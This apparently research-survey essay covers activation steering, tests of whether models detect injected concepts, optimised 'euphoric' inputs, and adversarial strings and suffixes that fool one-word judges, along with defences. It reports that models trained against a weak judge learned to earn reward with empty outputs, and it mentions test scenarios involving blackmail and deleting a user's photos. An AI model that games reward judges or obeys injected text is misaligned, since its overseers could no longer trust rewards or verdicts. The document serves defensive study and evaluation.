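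Vectors of equal length don't necessarily disrupt a model equally. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) steered models with a direction for pain. For comparison, Ferrara rescaled three random directions for each model and steering strength until they changed the next-token probabilities as much as the pain direction did, to within 3%. Without this matching, a model that reacted only to disruption might have seemed to react to pain.

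Testing the opposite direction is another useful comparison. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with either a "happy" or a "sad" vector made it less likely to blackmail in a test scenario. If the researchers had tried only the "happy" vector, they might have concluded that positive emotion prevents blackmail.

The designer can write a few dozen ordinary sentences, some about cold and some about trains or paperwork, and record the projection and the probability of "Winter" for each. If cold produces the answer, sentences with higher projections should make "Winter" more likely, and the searched suffix should fit this pattern. If the suffix raises the probability of "Winter" far more than ordinary sentences with the same projection do, most of its effect probably comes from something else.

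### Removing the direction

The most direct test leaves the suffix in the prompt and removes its effect along the cold direction. Let $\hat v$ be the direction scaled to length 1, and $p_0$ the activation's projection onto it with no suffix. While the model runs, the program replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h - p_0)\,\hat v$$

In the earlier two-number example, the activation was $(1, 2)$ without a suffix and $(4, 8)$ after a suffix that added both cold and unrelated content. The formula turns $(4, 8)$ into $(1, 8)$, which returns the cold component to its value without the suffix and leaves the other component unchanged. Setting the projection to zero would give $(0, 8)$, which puts the cold component below its normal value for this question and is more likely to cause damage.

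If cold carries the effect, "Winter" should fall back towards 6%. If the model is following an instruction, it should stay near 58%.

A reversion to "Summer" is weak evidence on its own, because damage to the model can also cause it. "Summer" was the model's usual answer without the suffix. If the removal impairs the model's use of what it has read, the model may ignore the suffix and answer "Summer" even if the suffix never worked through cold. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such damage in Gemma 3 27B, whose replies lost coherence under strong steering after a particular direction was removed.

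The last two rows of the table are controls for this. Removing a random direction leaves "Winter" at 57%, even though it changes the activations by the same amount, and removing cold barely changes the tulip answer. If the tulip answer had dropped to 40%, the reversion would have been weak evidence that the prompt works through cold.

The designer should also remove the direction when testing the suffix "reply Winter". If that suffix stops working too, the direction probably represents the word "Winter", and removing it blocks the answer however the model arrived at it.

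If the answer doesn't revert, the result is also hard to interpret, because the words about frost are still in the prompt and later layers can use them to rebuild the representation. The removal therefore has to cover every position from the suffix onwards and every layer from the chosen one onwards. Adding the direction without the suffix tests whether cold is enough by itself, much as vectors recovered from Akar's suffixes were often enough to produce German.

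### Do models notice injected concepts?

Control questions and removal tests are central to a dispute over whether language models can detect changes to their own activations. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a steering vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. According to Macar and colleagues' summary, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms.

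Naming the concept is weaker evidence that the model detected an injection than saying "yes" seems to be, because a vector for "bread" makes the model more likely to write "bread" in any context. The vector has no obvious connection with the idea of an injection, but the "yes" could still come from a shortcut if steering makes the model more likely to say "yes" to any question.

Godet tested this in a 2025 online post, *Introspection or confusion?*, by asking a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model whether it believed that 1+1=3. Stronger steering moved the model towards "Yes" on this question much as it did on the detection question. Random vectors had a similar effect on the detection question.

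The natural score subtracts one shift from the other. Let $g(q)$ be the logit gap of "Yes" over "No" on question $q$. With $d$ as the detection question and $f$ as a factual question whose right answer is "No",

$$S = \big[g_{\text{injected}}(d) - g_{\text{normal}}(d)\big] - \big[g_{\text{injected}}(f) - g_{\text{normal}}(f)\big]$$

A general shift towards "Yes" affects both questions equally, so $S$ is zero. If the model detects the injection, $S$ should be positive.

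In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) calculated this for Llama-3.1-8B. They injected ten concepts at eight layers and five strengths, and used factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The logit shifts at four of the layers, averaged over strengths, were as follows.

| Layer of injection | Detection question | Factual questions | Difference |
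|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 | -0.01 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 | -0.01 |
| 16 | -0.38 | -0.37 | -0.01 |
| 30 | -0.41 | -0.39 | -0.02 |

Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question differed by an average of -0.01 and had a correlation of 0.999. From layer 8 onwards, the average shift was towards "No", by the same amount on both kinds of question. In this model, the apparent detection comes entirely from a general shift in the logits.

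The same data show how a score can make a weak effect look strong. At layer 0 and the highest strength, detection accuracy was 97.3%, but this measure counted any rise above the normal gap of -3.96 as a detection. The average rise was 3.19, so the average gap after injection was still -0.77, and the typical answer was still "No".

Lindsey's study included factual controls, and its models did not start saying "yes" to them. Godet objected that counting answers is too coarse. Suppose injection adds 3.2 to the logit gap between "Yes" and "No" on every question. If those are the only possible answers, a question that starts at -3.96 goes from a 2% chance of "Yes" to 32%, while a factual question that starts at -10 goes from 0.005% to 0.11%. An experimenter who counts answers would see detection on the first question and nothing on the second, although the shift was identical.

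#### Evidence for a signal beyond the general shift

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Without an injection, Qwen reported none in 30 trials and Llama none in 50. Those samples are small, and zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

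The researchers also asked 20 factual and personal questions while injecting concepts, with 750 trials per question and model. Qwen almost never said "yes" to most of them. One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", which had a "yes" rate of 22.7%. This may be connected with Qwen's tendency to guess "apple", which made up about three quarters of its wrong guesses about the injected concept.

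Godet's objection applies to these counts too, but Lederman and Mahowald also converted the activations at each layer into probabilities of "yes" and "no". On the factual questions, injection mostly left the ratio of "yes" to "no" unchanged or lowered it. On the detection question, it raised the ratio far above normal in the middle layers, even in trials where the model then answered "no". A general shift towards "yes" doesn't explain this difference.

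Controls that resembled the detection question produced many more false answers than the blunt factual questions, which had missed a large part of the bias. When the prompt said that the researcher might give the model the sensation of having hands, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of trials at one setting. At the same setting, it said "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Both rates were below the detection rate at that layer, so the bias does not explain all of the effect.

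Even a close control can differ in an unintended way. Lederman and Mahowald also showed each model a transcript of an experiment on another model and asked whether that other model had received an injection. At many layers, the steered models said "yes" about as often as they did when asked about themselves. At some early layers they said it much less often, and in an earlier version of the paper the researchers took this as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. But the prompt about the other model was longer. When the researchers wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, the "yes" rate fell too, and they withdrew that interpretation. A much shorter prompt about another model still left a gap in some cases, but the researchers now put less weight on it.

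Macar and colleagues tested whether a single "yes" direction could explain detection in Gemma 3 27B. If so, steering with the difference between two concept vectors, $A - B$, and with its opposite, $B - A$, should never both produce a detection, because one of them points away from "yes". Both directions produced detections for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detects, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts that it usually misses.

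This rules out a single "yes" direction but not Godet's explanation, since a large change in either direction could confuse a model. The absence of false alarms doesn't rule out confusion, because a run with no injection has nothing to confuse the model. Something more specific than confusion has to explain why some concepts work in both directions so much more often than others.

Their removal test is a good template for prompt search. They found 200 features that push the model towards "No" and are often less active after a concept is injected. When they reset these features to their normal values with the concept still injected, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. To check for general damage, they started the model's reply with a claim of detection and had it name the concept. Naming accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Resetting the features therefore removed about three quarters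 of the detections but only a fifth of the correct names, a difference that general damage is unlikely to explain. In the reverse experiment, they copied the features' values from injected runs into normal ones, which produced false detections in up to 25.1% of trials.

The result locates part of the mechanism, but if these features promote "No" on every question, suppressing them would also shift answers towards "yes" in general. Repeating the removal on factual questions and on the question about hands would show whether these features matter only for detection.

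#### What the models can report

Hahami and colleagues found better evidence of detection in the same Llama model when they stopped asking for a "yes" or "no". They showed it ten sentences, injected a concept at one of them, and asked which one. With injections at layer 2, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They also injected a concept at two sentences, with different strengths, and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths to cancel any preference for one position. The best accuracy was 83%, compared with 50% by chance. Both abilities disappeared when they injected at later layers.

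A general shift towards "yes" can't produce these results. They show that the answer depends on the location and size of the change, although the model may only be picking out the sentence with unusual activations.

Evidence that models can identify an injected concept is weaker. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen before it began its reply, it reported injections about as often but named the right concept much less often, especially with injections at later layers. Correct names therefore seem to come partly from the injected vector's direct effect on the reply's wording.

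Ferrara tested this with the pain direction in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in Qwen2.5-32B. Each model wrote an answer under steering and then had to say what had changed. A gloomy answer might reveal the steering, so a comparison run gave the model the same text without steering. In all but two of 108 combinations of emotion, strength, wording and smaller model, restoring the steered state increased how often the model named the emotion correctly by less than 2.5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 steered trials.

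Yet a linear probe could tell pain from sadness in these models' activations with at least 98% accuracy, and the state affected what they did. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain direction and at most 29% with the sadness direction. An activation can therefore represent something and change one answer but not another, so a suffix that fails one of the related questions may still have created the representation.

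The studies disagree less than they seem to. Yes-or-no detection in Llama-3.1-8B is a general shift, while Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B appear to have a signal beyond that shift at some layers. These models seem to detect that something is unusual much more often than they identify what it is.

### Inputs optimised to make a model "happy"

In the injected-concept experiments, researchers changed activations directly. *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 Center for AI Safety study by Richard Ren and colleagues, instead optimised inputs for a one-letter answer and then checked whether other measures also changed. It examines functional wellbeing, meaning that a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it feels anything.

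Williams describes the main measurement. The researchers put transcripts of two conversations into the model's context as if it had taken part in them, then asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" The model had to answer "A" or "B". From many such choices they estimated a utility for each experience, with an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. In a model of this kind, the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

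$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose $A$ about 92% of the time.

The researchers then optimised inputs that the model would choose over others. They called the results euphorics, and made three types:

- **Text.** Reinforcement learning trained the wording to win hypothetical comparisons. One result for Qwen 2.5 72B is a readable list of pleasant things, including sunlight, children's laughter and fresh bread.
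- **Images.** Gradient descent adjusted the pixels of a 256×256 image. People see coloured noise in the results, but the models describe kittens, baby pandas and smiling families.
- **Soft prompts**, which Akar also used.

All three used only the forced choices as their training signal. The image results are the most detailed. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, the image search started from noise and ran for 500 steps. For Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the image's utility began at about -2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and levelled off near 4.5.

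| Measure | Result with euphoric images |
|---|---|
| Model's rating of its own happiness, from 1 to 7 | Rose from 5.3 to 6.5 |
| Sentiment of open-ended replies | Rose by 0.48 |
| Share of positive experiences in a standard set of conversations | Rose from 79.3% to 96.3% |
| Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding | No meaningful drop |

The researchers optimised none of these measures directly, so the Center for AI Safety takes the shifts in self-reports and sentiment as evidence that the measures reflect a shared underlying construct. *AI Wellbeing* also reports in its abstract that the measures agree more closely in larger models. Ren made the same argument in Gioino's Fortune article, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (2026), noting that the images also made a model less likely to end a conversation.

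A simpler explanation is that the images make the model respond positively to everything. The forced choice and the rating both use questions about how happy something made the model, and the sentiment score measures how positive its words are. An input that evokes kittens could raise all three by filling the context with pleasant associations, in which case the measures would agree because they share a bias. Similarly, a sentence about frost could raise the probability of "Winter" and every other wintry word.

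The test scores don't separate these explanations. They make general confusion unlikely, but a cheerful tone needn't make a model worse at mathematics.

The measures also agreed only modestly in ordinary use. Williams reports an average correlation of 0.47 between self-ratings and forced choices across 42 models, so one measure accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. Closer agreement in larger models could mean that wellbeing becomes more coherent with size, or that larger models answer more consistently about a character. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, raised the second possibility with Gioino, suggesting that the system may be representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

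After seeing the image, the model could answer control questions that ask it to rate, from 1 to 7, how happy a stranger would be in a dull meeting, how heavy a suitcase is, and how well an essay argues its case. Higher ratings for all three would suggest a preference for high numbers, while higher ratings for only the stranger and the essay would suggest a positive bias. Reversing the scale, so that 1 means very happy, would test the preference for high numbers directly. The forced choice also needs a reversed version that asks what made the model less happy.

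One experiment in the study is harder to explain by tone. The model chose repeatedly between four options with uninformative labels, and each choice showed it an image from one of four pools: euphoric, good natural, poor natural, or images optimised to be unpleasant. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models chose the euphoric pool 61%, 82% and 78% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They also chose it more often than the good natural images, which served as an ordinary-input baseline. A bias towards cheerful words doesn't explain why a model would keep returning to an uninformative label.

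It may still be a preference without anything like pleasure. Williams argues that the available experiments don't adequately distinguish pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, judgements of value, beliefs about feelings, or role-play. For example, a model could choose the kittens because it judges them to be the better picture. On Williams's account, pleasure should also motivate a system to prolong the pleasant state itself.

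*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes checking whether several measures agree and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that induced it. The second criterion is better here, because measures that share a bias will agree anyway. The choices between unlabelled options partly meet this second criterion.

The study's researchers also trained linear probes that could be a starting point for a removal test. The probes predicted the models' choices from activations with 82.9% accuracy, close to the 84.6% accuracy of the utilities themselves. An experimenter could show the model a euphoric image, set the activations' projection on the probe's direction back to its value for a neutral image, and repeat the measurements. If the choices, ratings and sentiment all reverted while arithmetic and factual answers stayed the same, the measures would probably share an internal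 cause. That cause could still be a direction for positive tone, so the experimenter would also have to check whether removing it changed the ratings of the suitcase and the essay, and whether the model stopped returning to the euphoric option.

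## Judges and classifiers that answer in one word: weaknesses and repairs

Developers who want software to act on a model's judgement often ask for a single word. Code can branch on "Yes" or "No" without interpreting a paragraph, and one token costs much less than a written explanation. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its outputs, a judge's "Yes" can be the reward, and one training run can use thousands of verdicts that nobody reads.

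Typed decision models, as *JevAdvBench* (2026) describes them, return the probability that a statement is true, a choice among named options, or a level on a scale. They write no text. The best known is Jev, from TypeSafe. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared eight of these models with ordinary language models as judges of which of two answers is better. The typed models cost 37 times less than language models from 2026 and gave more consistent verdicts when given the same prompt twice, but irrelevant cues swayed them more. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

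### Why a small shift can reverse a verdict

A one-word verdict doesn't show how close the judge was to giving the other answer. Suppose a judge's logit for "No" is 0.4 above its logit for "Yes". If those are the only possible answers, "No" has a probability of about 60%. An irrelevant phrase that shifts the gap by 0.5 in favour of "Yes" makes "Yes" the winner with about 52%, and a program that reads only the verdict then does the opposite of what it would have done. If the gap had started at 6, the same phrase would hardly have changed the probabilities.

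Most of the cues Lukassen and colleagues tried worked this way, mainly reversing verdicts the model was unsure of. Good calibration, meaning that verdicts given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, did not protect against them. A search can have a larger effect than an accidental cue because it continues until it finds a large shift.

### AdvJudge-Zero: strings that a maths judge accepts

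Li and colleagues built AdvJudge-Zero (NeurIPS 2026) to test judges of mathematical correctness. The judge reads a problem, a response and the correct answer, and replies "YES" if the response's final answer matches the correct one.

Given a problem and a cue for the last step of a solution, a beam search collects the model's most likely continuations of one to seven tokens, keeping 300 one-token strings and 5 seven-token strings. The program then puts each string into the judge's full prompt and records whether "YES" gets a higher logit than "NO". This takes 30 to 40 minutes for 50 problems on one graphics card. The strings resemble ordinary model output, with a perplexity between 1 and 100, compared with a million or more for strings from GCG. A model in training could therefore produce one by accident, earn a reward and learn to repeat it.

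In the first setting, the string replaces the whole response, so the judge sees no solution. In 22 of 24 pairings of six general-purpose judges with four problem sets, more than 90% of the problems had at least one string that the judge wrongly approved. There were often hundreds of strings, and the median string worked on 30.3% of the problems.

The number of strings matters a great deal. For Llama-3.3-70B on the MATH problem set, the top string succeeded on 32.7% of problems, the top ten together on 61.5%, and all 936 on 99.85%. The ten hand-picked strings from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) succeeded on 68%. In this case at least, the search did better because it found many more strings, not because its best ones were stronger.

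In the second setting, the string comes after a wrong answer, such as "Therefore," followed by the answer to a different problem. This is closer to the inputs a judge would get in practice, and the success rates are much lower.

| Judge | String replaces the response | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge (specialised, based on Llama) | 86% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91% | 28% |
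| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR (specialised) | 6% | 0% |

These are averages over the four problem sets. The two columns use somewhat different collections of strings, so small differences between them mean little. Without any string, the judges approved at most 2% of the wrong answers.

In the third setting, which supplies no strings, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was trained by reinforcement learning on 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B's verdicts as its reward. In five of ten runs, the judge approved at least 200 wrong outputs out of 8,000. Over these runs and ten more on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 88% of the 13,190 wrongly approved outputs were empty. A few hundred outputs resembled the chat-template fragments that the search had found, and Li and colleagues take this as direct support for their concern. The runs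 show that a judge's weakness can ruin training, but the main exploit the model learned, writing nothing, was much cruder than the strings from the search.

A low approval rate in the first setting didn't guarantee a safe reward either. General-Verifier, a judge that writes out its reasoning, approved under 4% of problems on every set, but all five runs collapsed when it supplied the reward. When a solution was cut off before giving an answer, the judge made up an answer in its own reasoning and approved that.

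### What the strings exploit

Li and colleagues next removed every string that contained a special token, a role name such as "assistant", a verdict word, or a word such as "answer" or "solution". They ran this test in the replacement setting, with strings found on other model families. The success rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% for Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% for Qwen3-30B.

The two judges evidently have different weaknesses. The text that Omni-Judge wrongly accepted mostly looked like part of the chat template or of the judge's own prompt, while Qwen3-30B also accepted ordinary text. Qwen3-30B approved a response consisting only of one everyday word and a comma on 50% to 87% of problems, depending on the set.

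Another check shows how easily a search can produce false alarms. When the researchers ran the search on Omni-Judge itself, using that judge's own prompt format, it returned 526 strings that the judge approved, but 491 of them contained a correct reference answer. These were not successful attacks, because Omni-Judge was right to approve correct answers. The search was rewarded for any approval, including approval earned by solving the problem. Each of the remaining 35 strings worked on only one problem. Screening for reference answers may have removed too many strings, because it rejected any string containing the answer to any of the 50 problems, and a short answer such as "2" can appear by chance.

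The same precaution matters for other benchmarks. In *DecisionRobust*, a test of typed decision models on text and images, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the measured success of attacks fell substantially when they checked whether the correct label had stayed the same.

Li and colleagues also measured how each successful string changed the judge's final-layer activation, by subtracting the activation without the string from the activation with it. In three models, a single direction accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in these differences. The average difference pointed slightly away from the direction for "NO" minus "YES", with cosines between -0.08 and -0.18.

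They call this result descriptive, not causal, because they examined only strings that had already worked. The gap is a linear function of the final activation, so any string that turns "NO" into "YES" must move the activation against that direction, and the alignment follows from how they chose the strings. The cosines are also small, so most of the change lay in other directions, and the analysis can't show which part of the change led the judge to approve. Finding out would take an intervention, such as removing one component of the change and rerunning the judge.

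### FlipJev: fixed instructions against searched suffixes

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested whether added text could change Jev's answers to questions such as "Is this news text about sports?" Jev receives the developer's question and the text to classify in separate fields. The attacker could only add to the end of the text.

The first tests used injections written in advance: commands to give the wrong answer, demands to ignore earlier instructions, false claims that someone had already checked the text, and forged copies of Jev's own output. None of these changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests on emails. Many of the tests reused the same emails, so they are less varied than the total suggests, but they are still strong evidence that Jev resists this kind of command.

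An evolutionary search followed. It kept the 16 best suffixes, made 64 altered copies in each round by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing words, and scored each copy by the probability of "no" that Jev returned. A suffix could have at most 32 tokens and could not contain words about the subject, such as "team" or "league" for the sports question, so the correct answer stayed "yes".

Across nine sets of documents, the search found suffixes that reversed 58 of 180 answers that Jev had first given correctly with a probability of at least 80%. Of the 58 suffixes, 50 still worked in at least six of ten fresh queries. Half of the successful searches needed more than 1,380 queries, and the success rate was still rising at the limit of 2,000. Jev could answer that many queries in about two minutes. In one email example, the probability of "yes" fell from 99% to 23%, a shift of about 5.8 in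 the log-odds, which is far more than it takes to reverse an uncertain verdict.

Searches guided by Jev's scores worked better than random changes. In a small comparison on three emails, two searches that used the scores each reversed one of the three answers, while random changes never raised the probability of "no" above 7%.

Liu and colleagues also searched for one suffix per document set, using the average score on ten documents. These suffixes reversed 114 of 264 answers on new documents (43%), while a neutral note reversed none. The rate ranged from 10% for news and scientific abstracts to 67% for patents.

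### What the transfer shows about answer bias

The researchers then tried each suffix on the other document sets, which came with different questions. Over all 72 combinations, the suffixes reversed an average of 18% of answers. The best suffix, found on full scientific papers with a question about computer science, reversed 90% to 100% of answers on five other sets.

A suffix that works on sports, companies and patents can't depend on the subject, so an obvious explanation is that it pushes Jev towards "no" whatever the question. Language models can favour "no" even without an attack. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

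A general push towards "no" could explain some of the FlipJev results, but not all of them. Each request included the same question in two forms, once as a statement to judge true or false and once as a choice between "yes" and "no". On five of the nine sets, the suffixes often reversed the true-or-false answer but never the choice, though a general push towards "no" should have affected both. On the other four sets, some of the choices changed too.

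The suffixes also don't seem to work as instructions. Shuffling their words removed the effect. When the researchers added a warning to the developer's question, telling Jev to treat the text as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it, reversed answers rose from 122 to 155 of 264. They think this was because the warning happened to contain words that some of the suffixes relied on.

They conclude that Jev responds to a surface pattern, an arrangement of words that resembles a second question about the label. This is plausible, but the correct answer for every target was "yes", so the experiments can't distinguish a push towards "no" from a weakened belief that the text is about its subject. It would help to ask whether a sports story is about something *other* than sports, where the correct answer is "no". A push towards "no" would leave that answer unchanged, whereas a weakened belief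 would change it to "yes". Control questions on unrelated facts would show how general the push is.

### Cleaning the input

The easiest repair is to clean the text before it reaches the judge. The drop from 30.4% to 1.4% on Omni-Judge suggests this could work well there, but it came from removing strings from the test, not from cleaning real responses. A filter that deleted every "answer" and "solution" would also damage honest responses. Li and colleagues tried a usable version on Qwen3-30B, stripping special tokens and tidying spaces, but the success rate went from 96% to 97%. They didn't report the same test on Omni-Judge.

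*Nameless Tokenization* (2026) also blocks forged control tokens, without deleting anything, by changing how the tokeniser encodes message content. On prompts without an attack, it produced exactly the same tokens as the standard method. But it doesn't fix a judge that accepts ordinary words.

Heavier cleaning of the input makes a judge less useful on honest inputs. In tests on judges of translations, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that splitting the text into different tokens reduced attack success to 16.8%, the lowest of the defences it compared, but the judge kept only 29.7% of its usefulness on honest inputs. Asking another language model to detect attacks gave the best balance between blocking attacks and preserving usefulness, though it requires an extra model call for every verdict.

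### Training on varied examples

Li and colleagues also used their strings to retrain each judge on 10,000 examples. Half had correct responses, and the other half had a string from the search, an ordinary wrong answer, or a string inside a plausible solution. They trained only a small set of added weights, which requires less compute.

This reduced Qwen3-30B's rate of wrong approvals from 98.3% to 0.4% on strings from other model families. The same recipe did not improve Omni-Judge, because 230 of its 265 training strings belonged to two types. On one problem set, 99% of the remaining failures came from imitations of the heading above the reference answer, a type that hardly appeared in training. The researchers then sorted the strings into nine classes and drew from each class equally often.

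| Strings used to train Omni-Judge | Wrong approvals on new strings |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4% |
| All 265, drawn at random | 32.3% |
| All 265, each class equally often | 10.0% |
| 5, from different classes | 1.3% |
| 10, spread over the classes | 4.0% |
| 20, spread over the classes | 12.5% |
| 50, spread over the classes | 99.9% |
| The 10 that worked on the most problems | 98.2% |
| The 10 from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* | 15.0% |

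Variety mattered more than the number or strength of the strings. The best figure, from the judge trained on five strings, is misleading because that judge also rejected 16.5% of correct answers. The failure with 50 strings is more worrying, since that training left Omni-Judge far worse than no training. Li and colleagues blame the two common types, which supplied most of the extra strings. They ran each version only once, and the same experiment on Qwen2.5-RLVR gave about 1% or less throughout, so ten strings may not be the right number for another judge.

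The retrained judges were fairly robust to 3,954 strings from a fresh search. Omni-Judge wrongly approved 12.3% of them with balanced training and 31% with random training. Qwen3-30B had looked almost immune, but its rate rose from 0.4% to 10.3%.

Most versions rejected almost no correct answers, but the correct answers in these tests had the same short format as those in training. A judge might learn only to spot odd strings, so a separate check used wrong answers without an added string. On MATH, the retrained Omni-Judge approved just 9 of 11,400 such answers.

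### The hardened judge under reinforcement learning

Using the retrained Qwen3-30B as the reward source gave the most practical result of the study.

| Ten runs on each problem set | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: median wrong approvals per run | 168 | 40 |
| MATH: runs with at least 200 | 5 | 0 |
| MATH: outputs that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| GSM8K: median wrong approvals per run | 86 | 17 |
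| GSM8K: runs with at least 200 | 3 | 0 |
| GSM8K: outputs that were correct | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The number of wrongly approved empty outputs fell from 11,594 to 74. The training model also solved more problems, presumably because it was no longer rewarded for writing nothing. It still drifted towards very short outputs in two of the ten MATH runs.

These runs sampled the strings at random rather than from the balanced classes, so they support retraining in general but not the nine-class method. Li and colleagues tried to compare the two methods with Omni-Judge as the reward source, but the small model never learned to exploit that judge's weakness, even without any defence. A reinforcement learning run can therefore end without exploits because the model in training wasn't good enough at finding them.

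### Testing with an adaptive search

Jev had no failures in 10,240 fixed tests but 58 in 180 searches, which is a good reason not to rely on a fixed list of attacks. Similarly, a judge trained on the ten hand-picked strings approved almost none of them, but strings from AdvJudge-Zero got 2% to 10% of problems past it.

After retraining their judges, Li and colleagues searched again for strings that fool them. None of 50 new strings worked on Omni-Judge, none of 807 worked on Qwen3-30B, and 18 of 685 worked on Qwen2.5-RLVR. Of those 18, 15 imitated the reference-answer heading and one was a correct answer in a slightly different format. The Omni-Judge result is weak evidence that retraining fixed that judge, because a true success rate of 2% would produce zero out of 50 more than a third of the time, and this kind of search had found little on Omni-Judge even before retraining. A different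 method, such as GCG or the evolutionary search from FlipJev, would be a harder test.

Such tests are affordable. A search of 2,000 queries on one email cost Liu and colleagues about 10 cents, and their whole project cost about $136. A useful test would run the search against the finished system, retry every successful string on new problems, and check that each "wrong" verdict really is wrong.

A test of the judge should also use exactly the request that the software will send. Liu (2026), in *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges*, gave Jev responses that mentioned the correct number but ended with a wrong final answer. (This Liu worked on AdvJudge-Zero, not FlipJev.) When the request's fields were in alphabetical order, adding one punctuation mark raised wrong approvals from 1% to 26%. With the fields in their original order, Jev approved none of the 200 responses, with or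 without the mark. Jev had passed the basic accuracy checks in both orders, so those checks did not reveal the problem.

### Repairs that still need evidence

**Referring close verdicts to a person** would catch many of the existing FlipJev cases. The average probability of "no" was between 36% and 55% with a suffix attached, compared with 1% to 9% without one. But the search stopped soon after the probability passed 50%. An attacker who knew about the rule would aim for a higher probability, though no one appears to have tested this.

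**Reversed questions.** The judge could answer both "Does the final answer match?" and "Does the final answer differ?" The verdict would be half the difference between the two logit gaps, so an equal push towards "Yes" on both questions would cancel out, just as a preference for one letter cancels out when two options swap places.

Asking both forms of a question doubles the number of model calls, and a suffix's effect would not cancel fully if it were stronger on one form than the other. The FlipJev suffixes that changed the answer to only one form suggest that the effects are often unequal. An attacker could also search for a suffix that works on both forms at once. None of the attack studies here tried the method.

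Evidence from ordinary questions is mixed on whether reversing a question exposes a judge's bias. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how a judge's verdicts change with the wording of its prompt, reversed questions were among the hardest items, so some judges may misread them. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten recent models pairs of opposite questions about moral dilemmas, over 1.35 million trials. One setting of GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on reversed yes-or-no questions, scoring -0.08 on a scale from -1 to 1. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their order, the same model showed a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, which reversing the question had not exposed.

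A majority vote among **several judges** should help if different strings fool different models. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B alone and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. This is the best evidence for any of these three options, but Gemma was the most vulnerable open model in the study. Replacing it with a stronger judge might have given much of the same improvement with one model call instead of seven.

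Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, but stronger dependence among the most accurate models.

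These correlations were measured on inputs that weren't designed to fool the judges, and the overlap in their weaknesses to an attack could be larger or smaller. Maloyan found that up to 62.6% of attacks carried over from one open model to another. A majority vote fails once an attack fools more than half of the judges, and *RoPoLL* (2026) shows that no other way of combining the scores can fix this without further assumptions. A convincing test would run the search against the committee's vote, run it again against the strongest member alone, and compare the results.
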